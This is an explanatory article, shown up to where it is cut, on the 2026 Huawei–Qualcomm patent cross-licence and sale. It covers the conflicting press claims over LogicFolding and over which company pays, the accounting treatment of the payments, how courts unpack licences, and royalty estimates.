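The dispute spread to other countries. MediaTek asked a British court to rule on FRAND terms, and its subsidiary HFI Innovation sued Huawei in Germany. The decisive case was in Brazil, where a court published two preliminary orders against MediaTek in April 2025, one over a 4G patent and one over a voice-compression patent. The court also asked customs to act, and officials at the port of Manaus later held shipments of MediaTek chips.

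A court document made public on 8 October 2025 showed that Huawei and MediaTek had settled. Huawei told ip fray that the settlement covered all their patent disputes and that its terms were confidential. The site concluded that MediaTek now has an exhaustive licence for its chips. That is plausible, since MediaTek would want its chip customers to be safe from Huawei's claims, but neither company has confirmed it. The order of events also suggests that the seizure pushed MediaTek to settle.

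The case showed that Huawei could put pressure on a chip maker without suing any phone maker. Qualcomm is the second-largest supplier of chips to Brazil's phone factories, after MediaTek, so it had reason to take notice. Huawei is not known to have threatened Qualcomm with similar action.

### Does the 2026 licence cover Qualcomm's chips?

Huawei and Qualcomm have not disclosed whether their cross-licence covers chips, finished devices or both. Huawei's spokesperson mentioned 5G devices, which doesn't settle the question. The licence probably gives Qualcomm's chips some protection, because they are its main product. It is harder to guess whether it also protects Qualcomm's customers.

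Whether the licence is exhaustive matters less for the patents that Qualcomm licenses to Huawei. If Huawei puts its chips only into its own products, it has no chip customers for Qualcomm to charge. The question matters more for the patents that Huawei licenses to Qualcomm, because Qualcomm sells chips to many of the phone makers from which Huawei collects royalties or hopes to. If the licence is exhaustive, a company that builds phones around Snapdragon chips could ask Huawei for a lower royalty when its agreement comes up for renewal.

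## What do the AI, computing and networking terms cover, and why is Qualcomm buying US patents?

The cross-licence lets Qualcomm use Huawei's inventions in computing, AI and networking. Qualcomm is also buying certain Huawei US patents in these fields, and owning them gives it rights that a licence does not.

### What an owner can do that a licensee can't

Suppose one of the patents covers a way of moving data between an AI chip and its memory. With a licence, Qualcomm can build chips that use the method without being sued by Huawei, but it can't stop competitors from using the method or charge them for it. It may also lose permission to use the method when the licence ends. As the owner, Qualcomm could sue competitors for using the method, license it to them or sell the patent, until the patent expires. In the US, that is usually 20 years after the application.

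According to ip fray's *IP License Agreements*, the chip company Navitas Semiconductor sued another chipmaker, Renesas, in Texas over patents it had bought. Navitas later confirmed that it had bought them from a company that owns patents but makes no products. It agreed to pay part of the price up front and part depending on the litigation. When Navitas sued, public records still listed Longitude Licensing as the owner. Records can therefore lag behind a sale, so a missing entry for Qualcomm would not show that its purchase had failed.

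A buyer normally takes a patent subject to the licences the seller has already granted, because the seller can't pass on a right to sue that it has given up. If Huawei has already licensed a company to use the memory method, Qualcomm can't sue that company over the method while the licence lasts. The patents would be less useful to Qualcomm if many of its competitors had such licences. It is not known how many do, and a licence for phones or Wi-Fi devices might not cover AI chips.

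Qualcomm is buying only US patents. Protecting an invention in both the US and China requires a patent in each country, so Huawei may be keeping the Chinese and European patents on the same inventions. If so, Qualcomm could use the memory patent against a competitor's US sales, but would still need the cross-licence to use the method in China, where many of its phone customers are based. This may be one reason the companies agreed on a licence and a sale together.

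### How AI patents differ from 5G patents

No standard specifies how to build an AI accelerator, a chip designed for the calculations in AI models. Most patents in this field cover one way of doing a job, such as laying out a chip, storing data close to the processor, linking processors together or running a model with fewer calculations. If Huawei has patented one method, a chip designer can often use another, which a phone maker can't do with a 5G SEP.

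Owners of these AI patents have therefore usually made no FRAND promise, but the licensee's alternatives limit the price. If Huawei's memory method saved a data-centre operator $1 million a year in electricity compared with the best free alternative, the operator would have no reason to pay more than that for it each year.

It is also harder to find out who is using an AI patent. The owner of a 5G patent can compare its wording with the published standard, which every 5G phone has to follow. The owner of a patent on AI hardware may have to cut open a competitor's chip and study it under a microscope. If the patent covers software that runs inside a data centre, the owner may see the evidence only after filing a lawsuit. US courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics by itself, so some patents on AI methods are easier to challenge.

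Networking patents can also be SEPs, because Wi-Fi is a standard too. In June 2026 Huawei announced a royalty of $0.50 per unit for its Wi-Fi 7 patents in consumer products, according to ip fray's *Huawei, HP ink global WiFi patent cross-license deal*. At that rate, a company that sold 10 million Wi-Fi 7 laptops would owe $5 million before any discount or credit for its own patents. Companies negotiating over AI patents usually have no published rate to start from.

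China's 2015 settlement with Qualcomm separated essential patents from other patents, and Managing IP reported that it also required Qualcomm to provide patent lists during negotiations. Huawei and Qualcomm have put both kinds of patent in one agreement without publishing a list. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much either company is paying for 5G patents, which carry a promise to license on FRAND terms, and how much for AI patents, which probably don't.

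### Does the deal include LogicFolding?

Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm would license the LogicFolding patents and did not describe them as part of Qualcomm's purchase of US patents. ITPro's *Huawei and Qualcomm sign agreement on 5G and AI advances*, which probably took its claim from Bloomberg, mixes up these two parts of the deal by saying that the purchase "reportedly" includes licensing for LogicFolding.

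In an ordinary chip, the transistors sit in a single layer and signals travel between them along fine wires. Longer wires delay the signals and use more energy. With LogicFolding, Huawei splits the circuits between two dies, which are thin pieces of silicon, and bonds the dies face to face so that a signal can take a short vertical connection to a circuit directly above or below it.

As a rough estimate, if a designer folds a square chip with 10 mm sides into two square layers of half the area, each layer has sides of about 7.1 mm, so a wire that ran the full length of one side becomes about 29% shorter. Peking University's design tool for LogicFolding cut wire length by 30% in the university's own tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*.

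He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the technique in Shanghai on 25 May 2026. Huawei wants to improve its chips without making the transistors smaller, because China can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. According to TechSpot, Huawei claims that its first phone chip with LogicFolding holds about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from about 155 million. Stacking raises this figure because it fits two layers of transistors into the same area.

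That phone chip appears to be the Kirin 9050 Pro, because the Kirin's figures match those in Huawei's papers. Huawei says the chip has about 50 million vertical connections, of which 10–15% carry signals. It also says that, at the same performance, the part of the chip that runs AI models uses up to 66% less power, and a main processor core up to 41% less. The Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a lab slice the chip open, and found the units that do calculations on the upper die. The lower die held mostly cache (fast memory) and circuits for moving data in and out. Tom's Hardware therefore questioned how much of the chip's logic Huawei had stacked. Huawei plans to use the technique in an AI accelerator, the Ascend 990, around 2030.

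The evidence that Qualcomm licensed any of this comes from Huawei, through reporters. Bloomberg cited a Huawei spokesperson on 5 October. Industry analyst Anshel Sag objected that only Bloomberg's report had mentioned LogicFolding, and wrote that "the Huawei PR machine is in full swing". According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the Chinese broadcaster 深视新闻 reported a day later that Huawei had confirmed to it that the licence covers LogicFolding patents and a type of optical link.

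IT之家 reported that Qualcomm posted its denial on its website on 6 October. It also quoted the English version, which the analyst Max Weinbach obtained from the company and in which a spokesperson called the claims about LogicFolding "not accurate". No published document from either company supports Bloomberg's report, and Qualcomm's statement contradicts it.

Each company has a reason to prefer its own version of the deal. Huawei is trying to sell AI products abroad, and Deccan Chronicle carried Bloomberg's view that the deal helps validate Huawei's chipmaking. Qualcomm may not want American customers and officials to think it relies on a chip technique from a company under US sanctions.

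The two versions may also differ over what it means for a licence to cover a technology. If the cross-licence includes all of Huawei's computing patents, it could include those behind LogicFolding even though Qualcomm never asked for them and has no plans to use them. Huawei could then say that the licence covers LogicFolding, while Qualcomm could say that the agreement has nothing to do with it. The contract could equally exclude these patents. Until one of the companies publishes more of it, there is not enough evidence to say that Qualcomm has licensed LogicFolding.

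### Why Qualcomm might want to own the patents

Qualcomm has not explained the purchase, but its plans for data centres are a plausible reason. In November 2024 it had no revenue target for that business. At its investor day in June 2026, it set a target of more than $15 billion for fiscal 2029. It expected $0.3 billion in fiscal 2026 and $5 billion in fiscal 2027.

| Data-centre product | When Qualcomm expects revenue to start growing |
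|---|---|
| Connectivity | Fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026 |
| Chips designed for a particular customer | About October–December 2026 |
| AI accelerators | About April–September 2027 |
| General-purpose processors (CPUs) | About April–September 2028 |

Qualcomm announced the patent deal in the quarter when it expected sales of custom chips to rise sharply. It expects these chips to bring in more than $1 billion from each of two large cloud companies in fiscal 2027. ITPro has reported that Qualcomm and Amazon are working together on several generations of custom AI chips and on optical networking.

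Qualcomm has been buying much of what it needs for this business. It agreed to buy Alphawave, which makes technology for fast wired connections (Qualcomm, 2025). It then announced that it would buy Modular, whose software helps developers run AI on different kinds of hardware (Qualcomm, 2026). Qualcomm is also supplying complete systems, the AI200 and AI250 racks (cabinets of AI hardware), to the Saudi company HUMAIN (Qualcomm, 2025).

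The Huawei spokesperson listed optical links among the technologies in the cross-licence, and they would fit these plans. Large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Electrical signals weaken quickly in copper at high speeds, so data centres use light over longer distances. The parts that convert electricity to light usually sit in a module at the edge of the equipment. Near-packaged optics moves them next to the processor, and co-packaged optics puts them in the same package as the processor. Both shorten the electrical signal's path through copper, which saves power. The spokesperson did not say whether Qualcomm is also buying patents on these links.

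Qualcomm is likely buying patents as well as licensing them so that it can use them against other companies, since these plans alone don't explain the purchase. Nvidia and AMD have sold data-centre processors for years and have patented many inventions. If one of them sued Qualcomm over an AI accelerator, Qualcomm could countersue, and the two might settle with a cross-licence. To countersue, Qualcomm would need to own patents on technology that the other company uses. Many of its 5G patents would be little help against a company that doesn't make phones or modems, and a licensee normally can't sue over Huawei's patents.

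This explanation assumes that Qualcomm has fewer useful patents in data-centre AI than in mobile phones. That seems likely for a company entering a new market, but there is no public comparison of its patents with those of its new competitors. Qualcomm already designs its own CPUs and AI processors, so it has some relevant experience. It warns investors that other companies may accuse it of infringing their patents, but most large technology companies give a similar warning, so this is weak evidence that Qualcomm is particularly worried about data centres.

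Qualcomm may have other reasons to buy the patents. Ownership would protect its use of the inventions in the US after the cross-licence ends. A sale also lets Qualcomm pay Huawei without agreeing to a higher royalty, much as the patent transfers after 2015 may have let it compensate Huawei without lowering its own rate. The purchase price would then affect which company is the net payer.

Huawei's reasons for selling are easier to guess. It sells little in the United States, so competitors have few Huawei products to sue over there, and Huawei has less need for US patents to countersue with. By selling, it gives up the chance to charge other companies royalties on their US sales. But a patent on an AI chip is hard to enforce, and a payment from Qualcomm now may be worth more to Huawei than possible royalties later.

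ip fray reports that Huawei has also sold Nokia several patents related to Wi-Fi 7, and that Nokia announced the purchase together with a patent licence for the carmaker Stellantis, Nokia's fourth large Wi-Fi licence with a carmaker that year. Nokia already charges companies to use its Wi-Fi patents, so it can add the new ones to its licences and use them to support its prices.

Qualcomm might do the same with any Wi-Fi patents in its purchase. It described the patents as non-cellular, which rules out 5G but not Wi-Fi, and it makes chips for Wi-Fi equipment. If it is buying patents essential to Wi-Fi, any FRAND promise Huawei made for them would normally bind Qualcomm too. Nokia's purchase is a weaker guide for patents on AI chips, because Qualcomm has no comparable licensing programme for them. Both sales suggest that Huawei is willing to sell patents even in fields where it is strong, since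 several rankings put it first in Wi-Fi 7.

### What the terms change for AI development

For engineers at Huawei and Qualcomm, the main change is a lower risk of lawsuits between the two companies. If the cross-licence covers a Huawei method for linking AI chips, Qualcomm can use that method without designing around the patent. Huawei can likewise use the Qualcomm patents that the licence covers, which could matter most when it sells AI products outside China.

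Avoiding a lawsuit can be worth a lot of money. Micron, which makes memory chips, agreed to pay $600 million for a five-year licence when it settled all its patent litigation with Netlist, according to ip fray. But the cross-licence protects Huawei and Qualcomm only from each other, so Nvidia, for example, could still sue either of them over its own patents.

As with any patent licence, neither company gets the other's AI models, chips or manufacturing capacity. Huawei lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing equipment, which limits its AI chips, and a licence from Qualcomm doesn't change that. Qualcomm still has to design its accelerators, find factories to make them and persuade customers to write software for them.

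The sale could even increase the risk of a lawsuit for other companies that develop AI hardware. Huawei has few American sales to defend, while Qualcomm will soon compete directly with companies that sell AI accelerators in the US. If those companies use the inventions without a Huawei licence that covers them, Qualcomm will have the right to sue and a commercial reason to do it.

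## Who is paying whom?

Qualcomm has agreed to buy patents from Huawei, so it owes Huawei something, but nobody outside the two companies knows which of them pays more once royalties are included. Press reports said that Qualcomm would pay Huawei, and Qualcomm denied that it is the net payer. Both can be true because the deal combines a patent sale with licences in both directions.

### Where each claim came from

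Many outlets relied on the *South China Morning Post* for the claim that Qualcomm would pay Huawei. 凤凰网科技 credited the newspaper with reporting that Qualcomm had agreed, for the first time, to pay Huawei for both patent licences and patent purchases. The South Korean site iNews24 also credited the newspaper, but added that the companies had not disclosed the size or direction of the net royalty. The Chinese site Guancha, in an article republished by HK01, instead credited Bloomberg and other foreign media.

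Other outlets presented the claim as fact. 澎湃新闻's *华为5G、AI专利授权取得突破，高通付费获得逻辑折叠等专利* (2026) reported that the paying side had changed and that Qualcomm was now paying licence fees to Huawei. The News International's *Qualcomm signs deal to license Huawei patents for 5G, AI* described a reversal of roles. Tom's Hardware wrote that "the firm announced" Qualcomm would pay for patent rights. The joint announcement mentions a purchase, which implies a price, but no payment for the licence. IT之家 checked both companies' press releases and found nothing in either about Qualcomm paying.

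凤凰网科技 and Guancha made the stronger claim, in nearly identical words, that this was Huawei's first "income-positive" (收入转正) agreement with Qualcomm. The phrase is not in the joint announcement, and neither outlet quotes anyone using it. It probably came from Huawei, which had given 凤凰网科技 extra material for its report.

"Income-positive" could mean that Huawei now receives more from Qualcomm than it pays. Huawei says its patent business as a whole has brought in more than it pays other patent owners since 2021. The phrase could also mean only that Huawei now earns some licence income from Qualcomm, after years of providing patents for free. In that case, Huawei might still pay Qualcomm more than it receives.

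When Qualcomm responded on 6 October, one rumour was that all the money would flow from Qualcomm to Huawei, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. Qualcomm described the cross-licences, then said that reports calling it the net payer "under the agreement" were inaccurate. It confirmed the patent purchase in a separate sentence.

By "the agreement", Qualcomm may have meant only the licences, or the whole deal including the purchase. If it meant only the licences, it denied owing more in royalties than Huawei does, but did not say who pays more once the purchase is included. If it meant the whole deal, it denied being the net payer even with the purchase. The narrower reading fits the statement better, because Qualcomm mentioned the purchase afterwards as an additional point.

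Qualcomm also didn't say that Huawei is the net payer. The two sums might cancel out, or the balance might depend on future sales. A summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu says both companies corrected the reports, but the article below it attributes the correction only to Qualcomm.

In the joint announcement, John Han praised Qualcomm's 5G licensing programme. This suggests that Huawei has agreed to pay some royalties, but he did not say so directly.

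In October 2026, ip fray called the arrangement a "license-plus" deal and argued that the companies could describe it differently "without anyone necessarily lying". It attributed the disagreement to unpacking, which means working out the royalty for each side's patents from a deal that combines several exchanges.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that over the life of the deal, Huawei owes Qualcomm $100 million in royalties, while Qualcomm owes Huawei $60 million in royalties and $70 million for patents it buys. Qualcomm owes $130 million in total, so it pays Huawei the difference of $30 million.

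Huawei could truthfully say that Qualcomm is paying it $30 million. Qualcomm could truthfully reply that Huawei owes $40 million more in royalties under the licences than Qualcomm does. A reporter who didn't know about the royalties might conclude from the $30 million that Huawei had the more valuable patents.

The companies could also write different royalties and a different patent price into the contract without changing the final payment. Every row of this table leaves Qualcomm paying $30 million:

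| Huawei's royalty ($ million) | Qualcomm's royalty ($ million) | Price of the patents ($ million) | Balance on royalties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 70 | Huawei pays 40 |
| 130 | 60 | 100 | Huawei pays 70 |
| 70 | 60 | 40 | Huawei pays 10 |
| 100 | 120 | 10 | Qualcomm pays 20 |

Qualcomm's net payment equals its royalty plus the patent price, minus Huawei's royalty. Someone who knew the net payment and the patent price could work out only the difference between the two royalties. If the net payment is $30 million and the patent price is $70 million, Huawei's royalty must be $40 million more than Qualcomm's, but Huawei could owe $100 million and Qualcomm $60 million, or Huawei $1,040 million and Qualcomm $1,000 million.

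The companies have only limited freedom to set the price. If the patents would sell for about $70 million on the open market, a price of $10 million would be hard to justify to auditors and tax authorities. But buyers rarely publish what they paid for patents on chips or AI, so estimating the market value takes some judgement.

The net payer can also change from year to year. Suppose Qualcomm pays the $70 million when the sale closes, and Huawei pays its extra $40 million in royalties in equal parts over five years. Qualcomm would pay $62 million net in the first year, and Huawei would pay $8 million net in each of the next four.

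Past sales could change the balance again. The companies' previous licence expired on 31 December 2024, according to ip fray's *Qualcomm settles with China’s Transsion (Africa’s smartphone market leader)*, which cites a European court ruling in a case between Huawei and the router maker Netgear. If the new deal covers phones that Huawei sold after that date, Huawei may owe Qualcomm royalties on them. In the example, an extra $40 million for those phones would turn Qualcomm's $30 million net payment into a $10 million net payment by Huawei.

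Huawei and Qualcomm have backdated an agreement before. *Huawei, Qualcomm see room for synergy after settling patent dispute* (Ma, 2020) reports that the $1.8 billion Huawei agreed to pay in 2020 was for royalties owed for 2019 and the first half of 2020. The cross-licence to Huawei's patents was also backdated, to cover sales from 1 January 2020.

### Which company probably owes more in royalties?

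In a cross-licence, one company may owe far more than the other because it has weaker patents, sells more products, or both. The English judge Meade (2026) made this point in *Samsung v. ZTE*, when he set the terms of a cross-licence between the two phone makers. Both sides agreed that Samsung would be the net payer because it sold far more phones.

Huawei and Qualcomm are harder to compare because they sell different products. Huawei sells phones, and Qualcomm has traditionally charged royalties as a percentage of a phone's price. Qualcomm sells chips, which cost much less than the phones that contain them. If each company pays only for its own products, Huawei could easily owe more, even if the two 5G portfolios are about equally strong.

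Qualcomm could instead be the net payer if Huawei's licence also protects the phone makers that buy Qualcomm's chips, because Qualcomm would then in effect be paying on behalf of a large part of the Android market.

Qualcomm's denial is the best direct evidence because the company made it on the record, though a carefully worded denial can be accurate and still omit a lot. Investors could sue Qualcomm, which is listed on a US stock exchange, if it misled them about an important contract. Huawei is not listed, and its claim to be "income-positive" reached the public without a named speaker.

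Both companies also have reasons to stress the parts of the deal that make them look good. In August 2026, Huawei announced a Wi-Fi patent licence with HP, calling it a "milestone agreement" that reflected Huawei's technological strength. HP then issued its own statement saying that the deal had settled a legal dispute, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei reports mixed results as HP dispute ends and U.S. trial nears*. Both descriptions could be accurate, but Huawei's did not mention the dispute.

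The simplest inference from the public statements is that Huawei owes at least as much in royalties as Qualcomm does, and that Qualcomm returns some or all of that money by buying patents from Huawei. Qualcomm pays more overall only if the purchase price exceeds the difference in royalties.

### How Qualcomm must account for the payments

If Huawei pays Qualcomm royalties, it is Qualcomm's customer. Under the US accounting rules on revenue, ASC 606, Qualcomm must then subtract any payments it makes to Huawei from its revenue unless it receives a distinct good or service in return. "Distinct" roughly means that Qualcomm could use what it bought separately from its sale to Huawei.

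The exception applies only up to fair value, roughly what the item would fetch in an ordinary sale between unrelated parties. If the company pays more than that, it must subtract the excess from revenue. If it can't reasonably estimate the fair value, it must subtract the whole payment. Without this rule, a company could inflate its sales by overcharging a customer and returning the money as payment for something worthless.

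In the example, Huawei owes Qualcomm $100 million in royalties and Qualcomm buys patents for $70 million. Leaving aside Qualcomm's own royalty, it could record the deal in several ways:

| Fair value of the patents | Licensing revenue Qualcomm reports | Value of the patents in its accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $100 million | $70 million |
| $50 million | $80 million | $50 million |
| Qualcomm can't estimate it | $30 million | Nothing |

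The cash is the same in every row. In the first row, investors see a licensing business that earned $100 million, and Qualcomm spreads the cost of the patents over the years it expects to use them. In the last, they see one that earned $30 million. Similarly, Qualcomm can treat the royalty it owes Huawei as a cost if it is paying a fair price for a distinct licence. Otherwise, it has to subtract the royalty from revenue.

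Qualcomm therefore has a reason to prefer a high patent price, as long as its auditors accept it. There is no evidence that it overpaid for the patents, and the fair-value test makes it harder to choose a price just to improve its reported revenue.

Qualcomm's 2026 fiscal year ended in September, before the announcement, so Tom's Hardware concluded that the deal would not appear in that year's fourth-quarter results. But an ip fray headline said that renewals with Apple, Huawei and the phone maker Transsion had "fueled" Qualcomm's annual licensing revenue. A contract signed in October normally can't add revenue to a year that ended in September, so the headline is weak evidence that Qualcomm recorded Huawei royalties in fiscal 2026.

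A settlement payment to an unnamed customer in the September quarter would not show that Qualcomm had paid Huawei, since Qualcomm has many customers. The timing alone wouldn't rule Huawei out, because if a dispute existed at the end of the year and was settled soon afterwards, companies sometimes have to record the cost in that year. Evidence linking the payment to Huawei would have to name the company or describe the dispute.

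### Why later negotiators care about the split

A company negotiating a FRAND licence will usually ask what similar companies pay. If Huawei sells 100 million phones during the agreement, a royalty of $100 million is $1 a phone. Had the companies instead set the royalty at $70 million and the patent price at $40 million, each $30 million lower, Huawei would be paying 70 cents a phone, but the final payment between the companies would be the same. Another phone maker would much rather start talks with Qualcomm from 70 cents than from $1.

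This gives Qualcomm a reason to compensate Huawei by buying patents instead of lowering the royalty, as it had already considered doing in 2013. A phone maker with no useful patents to sell could not ask for the same treatment.

Huawei would want the contract to show a low royalty for Qualcomm's patents and a high one for its own, which it could cite in talks with other chip makers and phone makers. If the companies couldn't agree on the two royalties, they could have written a single net sum into the contract and each explained it in its own way. It is not known whether they did.

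Patent sales often form part of larger deals between companies that make products. ip fray described transfers between Panasonic and Oppo, and between Nokia and Huawei, as typical. Anyone estimating a royalty from a licence may therefore also need to look for a patent sale between the same companies.

For the next few years, Qualcomm probably won't have many phone makers asking about Huawei's rate. It renewed Apple's licence in September 2026, and Transsion's runs to the end of 2031. According to ip fray, Qualcomm's round of 5G renewals is over and the next will begin in its 2030 fiscal year. Huawei could use the agreement sooner if it is still negotiating with companies that use its patents.

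### What *Samsung v. ZTE* shows about unpacking

A confidential contract can still influence later royalties because courts can see it. In *Samsung v. ZTE*, ZTE obtained Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital through disclosure, the process that requires each side in an English lawsuit to hand over relevant documents. A company in a future lawsuit with Huawei or Qualcomm could ask for their 2026 agreement in the same way.

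Samsung and ZTE agreed that they should renew their cross-licence but not on the price. Samsung argued for no more than $200 million and ZTE for $731 million, the sum that the Chinese court later set. Each relied mainly on comparable licences, which are earlier deals that a court can use to estimate a fair royalty.

For comparison, Samsung chose licences to ZTE's own patents, including their 2021 agreement and a 2020 agreement between ZTE and Apple. ZTE replied that it had accepted low prices in both because US sanctions had left it short of cash. ZTE pointed to what Samsung paid other patent owners, such as Ericsson and Nokia. Samsung objected that those companies had much stronger patents and were more willing to sue.

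Samsung's 2022 licence with Huawei was a possible compromise. Both sides tentatively suggested that it fell between ZTE's low-priced deals and Samsung's licences with Ericsson and Nokia. Meade considered the Huawei licence and the problems of unpacking it, but based his award on ZTE's agreement with Apple. The public version of his judgment blacks out confidential information about the licences, so another phone maker would probably need disclosure in its own lawsuit to learn what Samsung and Huawei agreed.

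To turn a lump sum into a royalty, a court has to estimate how many products the sum covers and how the parties valued them. The issues in *Samsung v. ZTE* included forecasts of future sales, discounts and interest on past sales, the relative value of 4G and 5G, and patents that had expired or were still pending. The court also had to decide whether to express the royalty as a percentage of the phone's price or as an amount per phone.

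Each of these choices can change the result a lot. Suppose a phone maker pays $100 million to cover 50 million phones it has already sold and 150 million it expects to sell. If every phone counts equally, the royalty is 50 cents per phone. If the parties agree to charge half the normal rate for past sales, the royalty on each future phone rises to about 57 cents. If the phone maker instead expects to sell 250 million phones, and past sales are not discounted, the royalty falls to about 33 cents.

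The court then repacks the royalty by applying it to the new licensee's expected sales. It may also adjust for unusual conditions in the earlier deal. According to Cleary Gottlieb, Meade raised the rate implied by the ZTE–Apple licence by 12.5% because ZTE was licensing out its patents for the first time, and by a further 5% because the deal had undervalued ZTE's 5G patents. He found that Samsung's 2021 licence gave those patents "minimal if any value".

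A future licensor could argue that US sanctions had similarly weakened Huawei's position with Qualcomm, but that would be harder to argue than it was for ZTE. Meade found that ZTE had been far from ready to go to court over its patents when it made its deals, whereas Huawei had already sued MediaTek and had been earning licensing income since 2011.

The Huawei–Qualcomm agreement would also be harder to break down into separate payments than ZTE's licences with Samsung and Apple. Meade could concentrate on what Samsung should pay for its phones because Samsung was clearly the net payer. For Huawei and Qualcomm, a court would have to value two large portfolios used in different products, along with AI and computing patents that may carry no FRAND promise. It would also have to estimate the value of the purchased patents. In the invented example, lowering that estimate from $70 million to $50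 million would cut the difference between the two royalties from $40 million to $20 million.

A judge might find the result too uncertain to use. Samsung argued that ZTE's 2024 licences with Vivo, Oppo and Xiaomi could not be reliably unpacked, and Huawei or Qualcomm could make the same argument if someone else tried to rely on their agreement.

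## How much is the agreement worth to each company?

At Qualcomm's published rates, Huawei would owe at most about $650 million a year in royalties on 50 million phones. The real sum is probably well below that, partly because Huawei licenses its own patents in return. Income from Qualcomm would add little to Huawei's research budget of about $28 billion a year.

### Qualcomm's licensing revenue

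QTL earned about $5.6 billion in Qualcomm's 2026 fiscal year. RTTNews (2026) put its revenue for the final quarter at $1.30 billion, 7% less than a year earlier. Qualcomm expects $1.3–1.5 billion for the next quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Qualcomm Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's earnings call of 4 November 2026.

| Quarter | QTL revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $1.59 billion | Qualcomm |
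| January–March 2026 | $1.4 billion | Qualcomm |
| April–June 2026 | $1.3 billion | Qualcomm |
| July–September 2026 | $1.30 billion | RTTNews |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | $1.3–1.5 billion | AlphaSense |

QTL made a pre-tax profit of $918 million in the September quarter, according to Zacks' *QCOM Q4 Earnings Beat Estimates on Robust Automotive Growth*. That is about 70% of its revenue, compared with 24% for the chip business. Qualcomm expects QTL's margin to rise to 72–76% in the December quarter. Because of these margins, licensing matters more to Qualcomm's profit than to its sales. In fiscal 2024 it brought in about 14% of revenue but close to 30% of profit, as IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reported.

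Qualcomm signed the agreement during a slump in phone sales. Global shipments fell 20% in the September quarter, to a 14-year low, because demand from AI data centres had made memory chips more expensive, according to CNA's *Qualcomm shares slide as smartphone weakness clouds growth push*. QTL's revenue fell much less. Higher phone prices may have helped, since Qualcomm's royalty on cheaper phones is a percentage of the phone's price.

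### Why the new licences did not raise the forecast

On the November call, finance chief Akash Palkhiwala said that renewing the Apple, Huawei and Transsion licences left QTL's revenue run rate unchanged, according to Zacks' *QCOM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights Data Center Ramp and Handset Risks*. A run rate is the current pace of revenue, usually stated as an annual sum. AlphaSense reported that Qualcomm's long-term licensing forecast also stayed the same.

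This is surprising, because Qualcomm had left Huawei out of its forecasts in February 2025, so renewed payments from Huawei should normally add revenue. But Palkhiwala was talking about three agreements together, and Apple's is probably much larger than Huawei's. If a company about Apple's size sells 200 million phones a year, cutting its royalty by $3.25 per phone would cost Qualcomm $650 million a year. A modest discount for Apple could therefore cancel out everything Huawei pays, though Qualcomm has not said that it gave Apple one.

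Apple is replacing Qualcomm's modem chips with its own but still renewed its patent licence with Qualcomm. Transsion's renewal lasts five years and covers 4G and 5G patents, according to World IP Review's *Qualcomm and Transsion sign five-year cross-licensing deal* (2026). Neither royalty rate is public, so we cannot subtract these companies' payments to find Huawei's share.

Qualcomm might also have assumed in its more recent long-term forecasts that Huawei would eventually sign. That would explain why the long-term forecast did not change, but not why the current run rate stayed the same. Or Qualcomm may have to subtract some of what it pays for Huawei's patents from the royalties it reports.

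The simplest explanation is that Huawei's royalties are small compared with QTL's total. The old licence covered October–December 2024, when QTL earned $1.535 billion. Qualcomm reported that QTL earned 4% more in the same quarter a year later, after the licence had lapsed. Growth elsewhere may have offset the loss of Huawei's royalties, but a loss of several hundred million dollars in one quarter would have been hard to offset.

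### How much could Huawei owe?

Qualcomm's published rate for its essential patents is 3.25% of the selling price of a phone that supports 5G and earlier standards. The rate applies only to the first $400 of the price, so the maximum royalty is $13 a phone. These terms predate the companies' 2020 agreement, and neither company has said whether the 2026 agreement uses them.

Suppose that Huawei sells 50 million phones a year, a round figure that is roughly its recent scale. If every phone supports 5G and costs at least $400, the royalty is 50 million × $13, or $650 million a year. That would be about 12% of QTL's fiscal 2026 revenue. The result depends on both the number of phones and their price:

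| Phones sold a year | All phones at $200 | All phones at $300 | All phones at $400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | $260 million | $390 million | $520 million |
| 50 million | $325 million | $488 million | $650 million |
| 60 million | $390 million | $585 million | $780 million |

An average price can be misleading because the royalty per phone is capped. If Huawei sold half its phones at $200 and half at $800, it would owe $6.50 on each $200 phone and $13 on each $800 phone, an average of $9.75. Calculating the royalty from the average price of $500 would give $13 instead. On 50 million phones, the total would be $488 million rather than $650 million. The relevant price is what Huawei charges its distributors, which is usually lower than the shop price.

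A cross-licence should reduce the total further, since Qualcomm also needs Huawei's patents. With a 30% reduction, like the one Sony received in 2015, Huawei's $13 would fall to $9.10, and the $650 million would fall to $455 million. Huawei has a larger cellular patent portfolio than Sony, so it could have asked for a larger reduction.

Huawei earned about $630 million from patent licences in 2024, according to ip fray's *Huawei earned over $630 million in patent licensing revenue in 2024*, and says that its licensing income has exceeded its licensing payments since 2021. If that is true and the comparison includes all royalties, Huawei paid less than $630 million to all patent owners combined in 2024, the last year of the old Qualcomm licence, and only part of that went to Qualcomm.

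Royalties of $300–450 million a year would fit this evidence, but so would a much lower figure. The estimate covers only essential patents in phones. Huawei may also pay for tablets, network equipment or Qualcomm's other patents, so its total bill could exceed the ceiling for phones.

### Did Huawei pay for the gap between licences?

The old licence expired at the end of 2024, about 21 months before the new agreement. If Huawei owed the full $650 million a year for that period, the total would be about $1.1 billion, or about $800 million with a 30% discount.

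Neither company has announced a catch-up payment for past sales, and the AlphaSense summary of the November 2026 call mentions none. In 2020, by contrast, the $1.8 billion catch-up payment was public from the start. Weston reported that Huawei was to pay it in Qualcomm's fiscal fourth quarter, the quarter in which the companies settled.

Qualcomm's forecast is stronger evidence. The company expects QTL to earn $1.3–1.5 billion in the December quarter, in which it signed the Huawei agreement. QTL earned $1.59 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so the forecast can't include an extra $1 billion from the agreement, though it could include a much smaller payment.

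The public figures make a large payment in the December quarter unlikely, but Huawei may still pay for the gap in another way. Qualcomm might record the money only after the deal closes, or collect it through higher royalties over several years. The companies could also have subtracted the amount from the price of Huawei's patents, or Qualcomm could have waived it.

### What the $6.9 billion means

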